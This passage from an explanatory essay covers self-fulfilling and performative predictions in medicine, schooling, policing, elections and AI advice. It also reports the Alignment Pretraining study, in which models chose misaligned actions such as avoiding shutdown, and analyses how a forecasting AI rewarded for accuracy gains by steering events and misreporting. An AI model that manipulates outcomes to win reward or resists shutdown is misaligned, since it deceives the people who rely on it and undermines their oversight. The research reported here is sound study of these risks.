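The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls when they move closer together. That alone doesn't show whether anybody is better off. But in this setting only one group's treatment changes, and which group that is depends on the old policy. If doctors used to treat everybody and now treat only patients with good prospects, those with poor prospects lose treatment, so a wider gap means they are doing worse. If doctors used to treat nobody, patients with good prospects gain treatment, so a wider gap means they are doing better.

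A high AUC on old records doesn't show that the new policy is safe, because harm depends on what the treatment does for the people who gain or lose it. Using simulations with moderate treatment effects and no patient data, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. The problem could arise with this kind of use, but the example isn't evidence that the score has harmed anybody.

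### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance, about 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both on the old records and after deployment has changed no outcomes, and they conclude that it is useless for treatment decisions. The proof is short. Write treatment as 1 and no treatment as 0. For each kind of patient,

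change in outcome rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × effect of treatment.

If the model matched the outcome rate before deployment and still matches it afterwards, the rate hasn't changed, so the product on the right is zero. Either doctors treat these patients as they did before, or the treatment has no effect on the rate.

A model can still be useful when survival stays the same and the model stays calibrated. For example, if doctors stop giving a treatment to patients who don't benefit from it, those patients avoid the side effects. The theorem also assumes there are only two kinds of patient, with different scores. With more kinds, the model could help some patients and harm others who have the same score, and the two effects could cancel out.

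The theorem doesn't apply to a model that is calibrated only after deployment. The stable forecast for the biased coin is an example, because it matched the chance of heads that it had helped to produce.

In both worked cases above, a calibration check would show that the predictions were wrong. The cancer model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30% do. The heart model predicts that 40% of patients will have heart attacks, but only 15% do. A common response is to refit the model. The refitted cancer model correctly predicts 30% survival, which is still below the threshold, so the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy. The harmful policy is now performatively stable, and refitting again would not change it. The refitted heart model predicts 15%. If doctors prescribe the drug only above 20%, they stop prescribing it, and heart attacks become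 more common again.

### What monitoring should measure

Hospitals still need to check models after deployment, because a model can get worse for ordinary reasons, such as changes in patients, treatments or equipment. A falling AUC might mean that the model is helping to prevent heart attacks or that it no longer works. The hospital needs more information to tell which.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues want monitoring to track treatment decisions and patient outcomes, including outcomes in subgroups chosen in advance. In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would fall from 50% to 30% just after doctors stopped giving them radiotherapy, a drop that should alarm people whatever the model's AUC. They say that current guidance from American and European drug regulators seems to focus mostly on predictive performance.

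Balcarcel and colleagues add that hospitals should record how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If doctors ignored most of the sepsis warnings, their response can't explain why the predicted falls in blood pressure didn't happen, and the model probably overestimates risk. If they nearly always responded, the apparent errors could be cases where treatment prevented the fall.

Comparing outcomes before and after a model is deployed can mislead, because a new drug or a mild winter could also have changed them. Both papers therefore favour cluster-randomised trials, in which some wards or clinicians get the model and others don't. These trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also measure the combined effect of the model and how its users respond to it, so a good result in one hospital might not carry over to another where doctors respond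 differently.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A school that predicts which pupils will drop out usually hopes to prevent it, which would make the prediction wrong. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on over 200,000 students.

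The system ranked students well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk. If schools had been able to act on the warnings effectively, that gap should have shrunk. Suppose the model predicts that 30 of 100 high-risk students will not graduate on time, and their schools then help enough of them that 90 do, about the state average. Two-thirds of the predicted failures wouldn't happen, and the model would look badly calibrated. So the accuracy of the warnings over nearly a decade suggests that any help they prompted was limited, and it is not evidence that the programme worked.

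But accurate predictions don't prove that the warnings had no effect. Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression discontinuity design. The system used fixed cut-offs to turn a continuous score into risk categories, so students just on either side of a cut-off had almost the same predicted risk but received different labels. Any jump in graduation rates at a cut-off is probably due to the label and what schools did about it. A higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5% (95% confidence interval −2% to 12%), so the effect might be useful or might be zero. If it were five percentage points for the whole high-risk group, about 65% would have graduated without the label, and the system would still have ranked students almost as well.

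The design measures the net effect of a label, including any discouragement, but only near the cut-offs. Students far below them may respond differently. In The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), a former student, Kennise Perry, objected that by calling children high-risk "you're not even giving them a chance". The estimate shows no sign that such labels were self-fulfilling overall. It makes a large harmful effect near the cut-offs unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

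One possible reason for the weak effect is that schools couldn't tell from a risk score what to do. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically collect data on what they did. When a student dropped out as predicted, the records didn't show whether her school had tried to help. About two-thirds of districts regularly used the system, and as far as Perdomo and colleagues could test, differences in use didn't explain the results.

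Experiments elsewhere have had modest results too. In 2014, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt a warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year those schools had slightly less chronic absence, with no effect on the other measured outcomes. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that warning systems can also reduce course failure. One year is too short to show an effect on graduation.

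Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Within a school, individual features such as test scores were only weakly related to who graduated. Features of the school and district alone identified a group of students at least as suitable for help. They argue that helping such students is harder than finding them. They warn against applying this conclusion to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

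### Patrols that produce their own records

Schools eventually learn whether every student has graduated, but police forces don't learn about every crime. They learn about some crimes from residents' reports and others because officers see them. If a force sends more patrols to places with more recorded crime, officers will see and record more crime there.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled predictive policing with an urn containing red balls for neighbourhood A and blue balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send a patrol to the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. Otherwise, the urn stays the same.

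Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60% of days in area A and on 50% of days in area B. A fair division of patrols might be six to five, with about 55% going to A. But if the police divide patrols according to all the crimes that patrols have found so far, A's share approaches 100% in the long run. Patrols in A find crime slightly more often, and A also gets more patrols because of the crimes they have already found. The shift is slow because old records still count. If the police instead divided each year's patrols according to the previous year's discoveries, starting from an equal split, the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B would rise by a fifth every year, and A would have 86% of them after ten years.

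If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, neither necessarily ends up with all the patrols, but early chance events have a lasting effect. One might settle at 80% of patrols and 80% of recorded crime, and the records would appear to justify the patrols.

The patrols in this model don't cause any crime, so the prediction of more crime in A is self-fulfilling only for the crime that officers record. Predicting that more crime will happen there is the same kind of error as the video platform's false estimate for a clip it never showed.

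Ensign and colleagues correct the runaway effect by discounting records from heavily patrolled places. When a patrol in A finds a crime, the force adds a ball for A only with a probability equal to the share of patrols currently going to B. The same rule applies to B, using A's share. If p is the share going to A, then A gains balls at a rate of p × 0.6 × (1 − p), and B at a rate of (1 − p) × 0.5 × p. Both rates contain the factor p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio six to five whatever p is, and the division of patrols approaches the true ratio. Crimes reported by residents weaken the runaway effect, but in the model they don't remove it without such a correction.

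The correction assumes that the chance of finding a crime is fixed in each neighbourhood. If patrols deter crime, that chance depends on where they go. If officers record minor offences in A that they would overlook in B, discounting by the number of patrols does not remove that bias. Mathematically, a runaway feedback loop can arise under simple and fairly plausible assumptions, but the size of the effect in a real city would depend on how much of its data comes from patrols.

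### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasts can affect people even when no official acts on them. A candidate forecast to get 52% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning, and a reader who sees the 80% figure may decide that her vote isn't needed.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran experiments on how people respond to election forecasts. People shown a probability of winning were more certain who would win than people shown the same race as a projected vote share, and many confused the two kinds of number. In a separate game, participants could pay to vote for their side, and fewer voted when the forecast made the result look nearly certain. If the favourite's supporters are the ones who stay at home, the forecast is self-defeating, which is the reverse of the bandwagon effect.

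The researchers suggested that such forecasts might have mattered in the 2016 US presidential election, when most forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a high chance of winning. In survey data from that year, Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result, and people with that confidence were less likely to report voting. This correlation doesn't establish that confidence reduced turnout, because people who pay little attention to politics might be both more confident and less likely to vote.

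The size of the effect in real elections is disputed. A game with small payments leaves out most of the reasons people vote, such as habit, a sense of duty and the other contests on the ballot. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed some voters polls suggesting a close race and others polls suggesting a clear lead before American elections for governor. The polls changed what voters believed about the race but had little or no effect on whether they voted. The study used polls rather than probabilities, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiments, but it is better evidence of how people behave in real elections.

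Even a small effect could decide a close election. If a candidate leads by 52% to 48%, she would lose if about 8% of her supporters stayed at home and all her opponent's supporters voted. If she leads by 50.4% to 49.6%, fewer than 2% would be enough. A forecaster couldn't detect an effect that small from the result, because a favourite with a 90% chance of winning should lose one time in ten anyway.

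### When a self-fulfilling prediction is objectionable

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) argue that a prediction can deserve criticism even if it comes true. Self-fulfilling prophecies, they argue, typically involve a mistake about how the prediction relates to the outcome. The forecaster thinks she is only describing the outcome, when her forecast is helping to bring it about. Normally a mistake leads to a wrong prediction, which prompts somebody to investigate. Here the prediction comes true, so neither a person nor a learning algorithm receives an error signal, and it becomes hard to hold anybody accountable for the result.

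*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes two kinds of prophecy. A "transformative" prophecy changes the outcome, as when a coma patient would have recovered but dies because doctors withdraw treatment. An "operative" prophecy changes only how the outcome comes about, as when the patient would have died anyway but dies sooner because doctors withdraw treatment. Only the first is self-fulfilling by the definition used so far, because the prediction makes death more likely only in that case. The moral difference between the two is very large, but in both cases doctors see a poor prognosis followed by a death, so they can't learn from either whether their predictions are too pessimistic.

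Some self-fulfilling predictions are welcome. A physiotherapist who tells a patient that she will walk again may make her practise harder and so help her to walk. A prediction that proves wrong is not always a failure either. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, mention a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases. And a correct forecast can accompany a bad outcome, as with Merton's bank. Whether a prediction is objectionable therefore depends on how it affects people, compared with what would have happened without it, and on whether anyone could discover that it was a mistake.

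Some critics object to predicting certain outcomes at all. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it stigmatises the students it identifies. The Wisconsin study supports part of this argument. It found that dropping out depended heavily on which school students attended, and labelling individual students tends to obscure that. But a label can also bring help, and the study's best estimate was a small benefit. The objection is stronger when a prediction is used to deny people something, as in the radiotherapy and ECMO examples, because withholding treatment also prevents the collection of evidence that could show the patients needed it.

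*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors kept treating despite a poor prediction. Those patients provide the best available evidence of whether patients whose treatment was stopped could have survived. They may not be typical, because doctors who continue treatment often see some reason for hope. If every hospital follows the model, there will be no such patients left to study.

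## How could an AI earn credit by making its own advice come true?

Suppose companies ask an AI which of two projects to pursue. Without a recommendation, project A succeeds 50% of the time and project B 60%. Staff put extra effort into whichever project the AI recommends, which raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points.

| | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends neither | 50% | 60% |
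| AI recommends A | 70% | 60% |
| AI recommends B | 50% | 80% |

A few companies go against the advice, so the record covers both projects. If the AI always recommends A, A succeeds 70% of the time and B 60%. If it always recommends B, B succeeds 80% of the time and A 50%. The record therefore supports whichever project the AI recommends, but only B is the right recommendation, because companies that follow it succeed 80% of the time instead of 70%.

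Checking the AI's forecasts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an AI that recommended A and gave it a 70% chance would be perfectly calibrated. Retraining wouldn't help either. A did better in this record, so a model fitted to it would recommend A again. In the terms used earlier, recommending A is performatively stable, but recommending B is optimal.

The mistake stays hidden as long as the 20-point boost is larger than the true gap between the projects. If B succeeded 75% of the time unaided, A's 70% success rate with the recommendation would be lower, and somebody might notice. The AI can earn this credit without trying to influence outcomes, or even having any information about the projects.

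### Effort and expectations

Some of the boost comes from the person who follows the advice. If she expects a project to succeed, she may work harder on it and take longer to give up. Researchers have studied a related effect, in which people do better because they believe an AI is helping them.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. They told some participants that an adaptive AI was supporting them, although there was no AI. Those participants expected to do better, and people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. But people who are good at puzzles may expect more of themselves, so this correlation is weak evidence that the expectations helped.

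Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Each did the task twice, once believing that an AI was adjusting it and once believing that the AI was off. The researchers told about half of them that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and told the rest that it was unreliable and had made performance worse. Both groups expected the AI to help, and both did better on average when they thought it was on. A model of their reaction times suggested that they were taking in information faster.

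More recent evidence is less favourable. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), suggesting to people that AI was supporting their computer mouse raised their expectations but had no measurable effect on their performance. The paper describes effects on objective performance in earlier studies as inconsistent and often absent. The experiments show fairly reliably that an AI label raises expectations, but not that it improves results. They also used simple tasks, which leave little room for the persistence that might matter in a project lasting months.

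Predictions about a person's own body may have a similar effect. Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, tested people's genes and then gave them, at random, either a high-risk or a protective result for obesity. One experiment measured exercise capacity and another how full people felt after eating. Turnwald told Medical News Today that in both experiments, people given the high-risk result did worse than those given the protective one. In some cases, the result people were given had a larger effect than the gene itself.

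However, telling people their genetic risk of disease may not change their habits. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, a systematic review, pooled six studies of physical activity with 1,704 participants. It found no effect, and the confidence interval excluded all but small effects. Most of those studies relied on participants' own reports of their activity.

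### Money, attention and coordination

Other people can also help make a prediction come true by acting on it. Many sales teams use lead scoring, in which a model estimates how likely each potential customer is to buy and staff contact the highest scorers first. *A Causal Approach for Business Optimization* (2022) warns that this can waste effort on "sure things", who would have bought anyway.

Suppose that 90 of 100 sure things buy without a call and 92 buy with one, while 10 of 100 undecided customers buy without a call and 30 buy with one. The team has time to call only one group. It follows the scores and calls the sure things, making 102 sales. Calling the undecided customers would have produced 120. But the scores look more accurate when the team calls the sure things, because 92% of the high scorers and 10% of the low scorers then buy, compared with 90% and 30% when it calls the undecided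 customers.

When a budget is fixed, supporting one option also takes resources from the other. Suppose the companies in the two-project example moved staff from the project the AI didn't recommend, lowering its chance of success by 20 points. Project A would then succeed 70% of the time and B 40% if the AI recommended A, while B would succeed 80% of the time and A 30% if it recommended B. The recommended project would have the higher success rate even if, with equal support, it would have been the worse one by any margin under 40 points.

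Some options improve because more people choose them. Suppose two file formats are equally good, and people can share files only with others who use the same format. If 70% of people follow the AI's recommendation and the rest split evenly, 85% end up using the recommended format. They can share files with 85% of people, while everyone else can share with only 15%. The AI would have had the same success whichever format it recommended. Its advice is still useful, because the average person can share files with about 75% of others, compared with 50% if everybody had chosen at random.

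*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) offers some evidence that a shared adviser makes people act alike. It compares each of 21 ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, and share prices moved together less. A single common factor explained about 17% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market in normal periods and about 11% during outages.

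This kind of success can be brief. When small investors sold heavily in normal periods, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes but had partly recovered three days later. An adviser who said "sell" might therefore look right within the hour but wrong by the end of the week. The reversal was weaker during outages, although most of these differences were only marginally significant. Xiaoxue He had no data on what investors asked ChatGPT or how it answered, so the study can't show that anybody sold because ChatGPT advised it.

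### The option nobody tries

If every company follows the AI and chooses A, the record contains no results for B, just as the video platform had no new data on the clip it never showed. A's 70% success rate then looks good compared with the 60% people remember for B from before the AI arrived. The lack of results for B helps hide the mistake, but it isn't self-fulfilling, because it doesn't make A more likely to succeed.

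Missing comparisons can also make good advice look bad. In *Decision Traces* (2026), an analysis of hiring records, a score for job candidates seemed to stop distinguishing better recruits from worse ones above about 73. The score may carry no information at that level, or managers may have preferred candidates with high scores, leaving too narrow a range of recruits to tell whether it does.

### Judges who have seen the advice

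Many outcomes are matters of opinion, and the person who judges them often knows what the AI recommended. A manager who chose a project on an AI's advice may also decide whether the project counts as a success. The advice can lead her to rate the project more highly even if it goes no better, just as viewers' ratings of a comedy moved towards the score they had seen.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can inflate an AI's apparent performance. In their preregistered experiment, 410 participants labelled quotations from community discussions. The main task used 200 quotations from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some people worked unaided, while others first saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label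 counted as correct if at least three of them chose it.

The researchers then graded the models against these human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model also chose. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Each model's labels stayed the same, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

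The suggestions also changed how common one motive seemed in the discussions. Unaided participants found only four quotations in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Relying on data went from the rarest of the three personal motives on the list to a tie for second.

Part of the increase in scores could be a real improvement, if the suggestions helped people notice themes they had missed. The experiment can't measure how much, because these subjective labels had no independent answer key. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the result, since in *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

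### When other people make the answer true

Soundslice is a website that converts photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Adrian Holovaty (2025) reports that the site's error logs began to include screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, which represents guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. ChatGPT had been telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played, but Soundslice had never had that feature.

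The site's developers considered adding disclaimers but built the feature instead, because so many new users arrived expecting it. ChatGPT's false answer became true because enough people had believed it. Anyone who checked the answer afterward would mark it correct, even though it had been wrong for the users who prompted the change.

In *Gaslight-driven development*, Niki describes a smaller case at the software company Instant. Its programmers used a command called "tx.update" both to create records and to change them. Language models kept writing "tx.create", which didn't exist, so Instant added it. Niki thinks this can be helpful, because models have learned from millions of other programming interfaces and tend to suggest the most obvious name, which a new user would probably try too. The drawback is that models will also suggest familiar names and methods to developers who are trying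 to do something new.

Both companies made fairly small changes that some users wanted. Holovaty was glad to help people but uneasy about building features in response to misinformation. The feature had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year. If ChatGPT had sent its users to a program that already played tablature, they would have heard their music at once, and Soundslice's developers could have worked on something they considered more important. These two anecdotes from developers show that the effect occurs, but not how common it is.

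### An AI that predicted nothing

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people behave differently when they think an AI has already predicted what they will do. They used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B (one-boxing), and nothing if it predicted she would take both (two-boxing).

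The participant chooses without knowing the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in Box B, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. One-boxing makes sense only if she treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. She might reason that if she takes only Box B, the AI has probably predicted this and put $3 in it.

The four preregistered studies had 1,305 participants in total, and no AI made a real prediction in any of them. In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined its contents. In the second, which had 601 participants, the share was 45% with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Chatting with a language model first made little difference. Across the two studies, the odds of taking only Box B were 3.39 times as high with an AI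 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

Each person who took only Box B gave up $1. If the AI always predicted one-boxing, people could earn $3 by taking only Box B or $4 by taking both boxes, and one-boxing reduced average earnings by 10.7% compared with everybody taking both. If the AI always predicted two-boxing, people could earn only $0 or $1 respectively, and one-boxing reduced average earnings by 42.9%.

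Naito and Shirado think that the AI led more people to treat their choices as evidence of its prediction. Participants in the second study estimated that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them anything about its accuracy. But that isn't high enough to justify one-boxing, even for someone who reasons this way, because she would expect $1.86 from taking Box B alone and $2.14 from taking both. The expected payoffs are equal only at an accuracy of about 67%. People who one-boxed also gave similar estimates to people who two-boxed.

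The researchers propose that one-boxers also expect their final choice to match the one they had been anticipating, so that choosing Box B suggests the AI foresaw it. Confusion may have contributed too. Several participants who took only Box B said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. But if it had expected them to take both boxes, Box B would have been empty. All participants had passed a comprehension check, and the published comments are only a selection, so it isn't clear how common this mistake was. The evidence that the AI changed people's choices is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it did.

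Predictions by human experts can have the same effect. The third study asked 303 people about hypothetical decisions, such as whether to accept an interview after another company had predicted whether they would look elsewhere. They gave up the extra option (the interview, in this example) in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The odds of giving it up were 1.67 times as high with the expert as with the AI.

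In the fourth study, 201 people repeated the box task for five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each choice. The "AI" always predicted one-boxing for about half of them and two-boxing for the others. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado say this is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, and point out that an observer might think the AI could predict people's choices.

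The starting figure was near 50% because of the design. If the same proportion of people one-box in both groups, the AI's successes in one group balance its failures in the other. The increase came entirely from the group in which it always predicted two-boxing. Roughly half of that group took only Box B at first, but only 30.6% did in the final round. Box B was empty whenever they took it alone, so many of them learned to take the guaranteed dollar as well. In the other group, people who took only Box B received $3 every time and had less reason to change.

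It is less clear that these predictions were self-fulfilling in the sense used so far, which compares the outcome with what would have happened without them. About 85% of people took both boxes with the random generator in the second study, but only about 69% did in the final round of the fourth study when the AI always predicted two-boxing. By that comparison, the AI made two-boxing less common, even though its record was improving. The definition better fits the group for which the AI always predicted one-boxing. About half of that group took only Box B throughout, compared with 15% with the random generator. Both comparisons are between separate studies, because the fourth had no random group.

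In the first round, people didn't know what the AI had predicted, so believing that it had made a prediction was enough to affect them. Their estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58% even as its record improved. The experiments used stakes of $1 and $3, and people might think more carefully about a job offer or their savings. The AI also had no real ability to predict anyone, so the studies can't show how people would respond to one that did.

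### Text about AI that shapes AI

A different loop can occur when a language model, rather than a person, responds to a prediction. Language models learn from text about AI, including science fiction and safety research in which AIs deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that learns to behave as this text describes would help make the text's predictions true.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. In two of the mixtures, about 1% of the text was invented documents about AIs behaving badly or well. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do in various situations. The table shows how often they chose the "misaligned" action, such as avoiding shutdown.

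| Training text | Questions matched to the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples improve the answers is much stronger than the evidence that bad examples worsen them. Adding bad examples made no difference on questions the documents didn't cover. After all the models received the same further training as assistants, the one trained on bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on good examples kept its advantage. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary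 text and given the same prompt.

Removing discussion of AI from the training data also improved the answers, which suggests that ordinary text about AI has some harmful effect. However, the filter flagged about 9% of the original data, so the two models may have differed in other ways too. The questions test which of two written actions a fairly small model selects, and it might behave differently when it can take the action.

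### Comparing advice with the best alternative

In the two-project example, even the wrong recommendation can leave a company better off. Without the advice, the company might have chosen B, made no extra effort, and had a 60% chance of success. Recommending A raises that chance to 70%, so the advice is self-fulfilling and beneficial, but recommending B would have raised it to 80%. To judge the advice, the company needs to compare it with the best advice it could have received, including the effort each recommendation would inspire.

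That comparison doesn't penalise an adviser for encouraging people. Suppose the extra effort prompted by a recommendation would raise A's chance of success by 35 points, to 85%, but B's by only 20, to 80%. A would then be the right recommendation, even though B does better without the extra effort. Recommending either of two equally good file formats is also right, because people benefit from using the same one. But it would be misleading to treat the chosen format's popularity as evidence that the AI had known it was superior.

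The boost is misleading when it hides a better option, as it does for A in the original example, or when it changes only how people judge the result. If a manager calls a project successful because the AI recommended it, the AI gets credit without having improved the project.

One way to apply this test is to give different advice to comparable groups. *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (2026) reports a 132-day trial among car sales specialists in one Chinese province. One group received a ranking of potential customers from a traditional system based on click-through rates, and the other from a new system based on a language model. The second group turned 9.5% more of its leads into sales. Both groups had a ranking to follow, so any boost from simply having one should roughly cancel out. The trial is good evidence that the new ranking was better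 than the old one, but a third ranking that sent staff to undecided customers might have produced more sales than either.

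## Does rewarding accuracy give an AI a reason to steer events?

An AI that recommends the worse of two projects can build a good record even if nobody designed or trained it to influence anyone. But training could also reward influence. Suppose developers score an AI on the accuracy of its forecasts, and people act on those forecasts. The AI can then raise its score by steering the events it forecasts as well as by learning to predict them. This matters for proposals to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions or makes forecasts. An oracle can still change the world through its answers, though some researchers think it would be safer than an AI that pursues goals in the world.

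### Why honest forecasts normally score best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A poor rule can reward exaggeration even when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, and she believes an event has a 70% chance. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, but 0.70 if she reports 100%.

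The quadratic score avoids this. If p is the forecast, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

1 − 2(p − y)².

This is the squared error from the earlier examples turned upside down, so that higher is better. A forecaster who is certain scores 1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong. If the true chance of the event is q, her expected score is

1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

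The last two terms are the noise and misfit from the coin example. When her forecast can't affect q, she can reduce only the misfit, which she does by reporting q. If the true chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting always gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Language models learn to predict text by maximising this score on each successive piece.

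G(q) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is q. Under the quadratic score, G is 1 when q is 0 or 1 and falls to 0.5 when q is one half. A theorem that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007 shows that G is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, for every strictly proper rule. It also shows that a forecaster who reports p when the true chance is q has an expected score equal to the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so misreporting lowers the expected score.

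Under any strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's probability, so it is higher for some probabilities than for others. This gives her an incentive to steer the event only when her forecast can change that probability.

### The best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied a forecaster who knows how her forecast will affect events and reports whatever gives her the highest expected score. They call a report honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what she believes will happen after she makes it.

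With two outcomes, a little calculus shows why she usually won't report one. Let R(p) again be the chance of the event after she announces p. Her expected score is the height at R(p) of the line touching G at p:

V(p) = G(p) + G′(p)(R(p) − p).

Here G′ is the slope of G. If G″ is the rate at which that slope changes, the slope of her expected score is

G″(p)(R(p) − p) + G′(p)R′(p).

As with the slope of the performative risk, the first term represents learning and the second represents steering. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't, so she can do better by moving away. A fixed point between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if G is flat there or a small change in the forecast has no effect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the probability of either is zero if the response function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth range of possibilities.

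Setting the slope to zero gives the size of the misreport. For the quadratic score it is

p − R(p) = (p − 1/2)R′(p).

For the biased coin, where the best forecast was 83.3% and R′ was 0.2, this gives the misreport of 6.7 points found earlier.

The formula also limits the error, because p is at most 1/2 away from 1/2. If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the chance by more than L points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most L/2. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best-scoring forecast is within L/(2(1 − L)) of it. With L = 0.2, the forecast is wrong by at most 10 percentage points and is within 12.5 percentage points of the fixed point.

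Errors close to the limit can occur. Suppose that 51% would be a correct forecast, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the event's chance. An honest forecaster would announce 51% and expect a score of about 0.50. If she announced 100% instead, the chance would rise to 75.5% and her expected score to 0.51. That is the best score she can expect, even though the event would still fail to happen about a quarter of the time.

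To see how large errors would be in less carefully chosen cases, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five possible outcomes. They found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them; the rest took too long to solve. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. A distance of 0.10 is roughly what results from overstating one outcome by seven points and understating another by seven. The researchers conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in this setting. The simulation is good evidence that large errors don't require a contrived response function. But it doesn't show how much influence real forecasters have, because the researchers didn't base the response functions on any real audience, and most of the functions gave the forecaster a great deal of influence.

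### Forecasting a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues' main example has more than one fixed point. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability of a run is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

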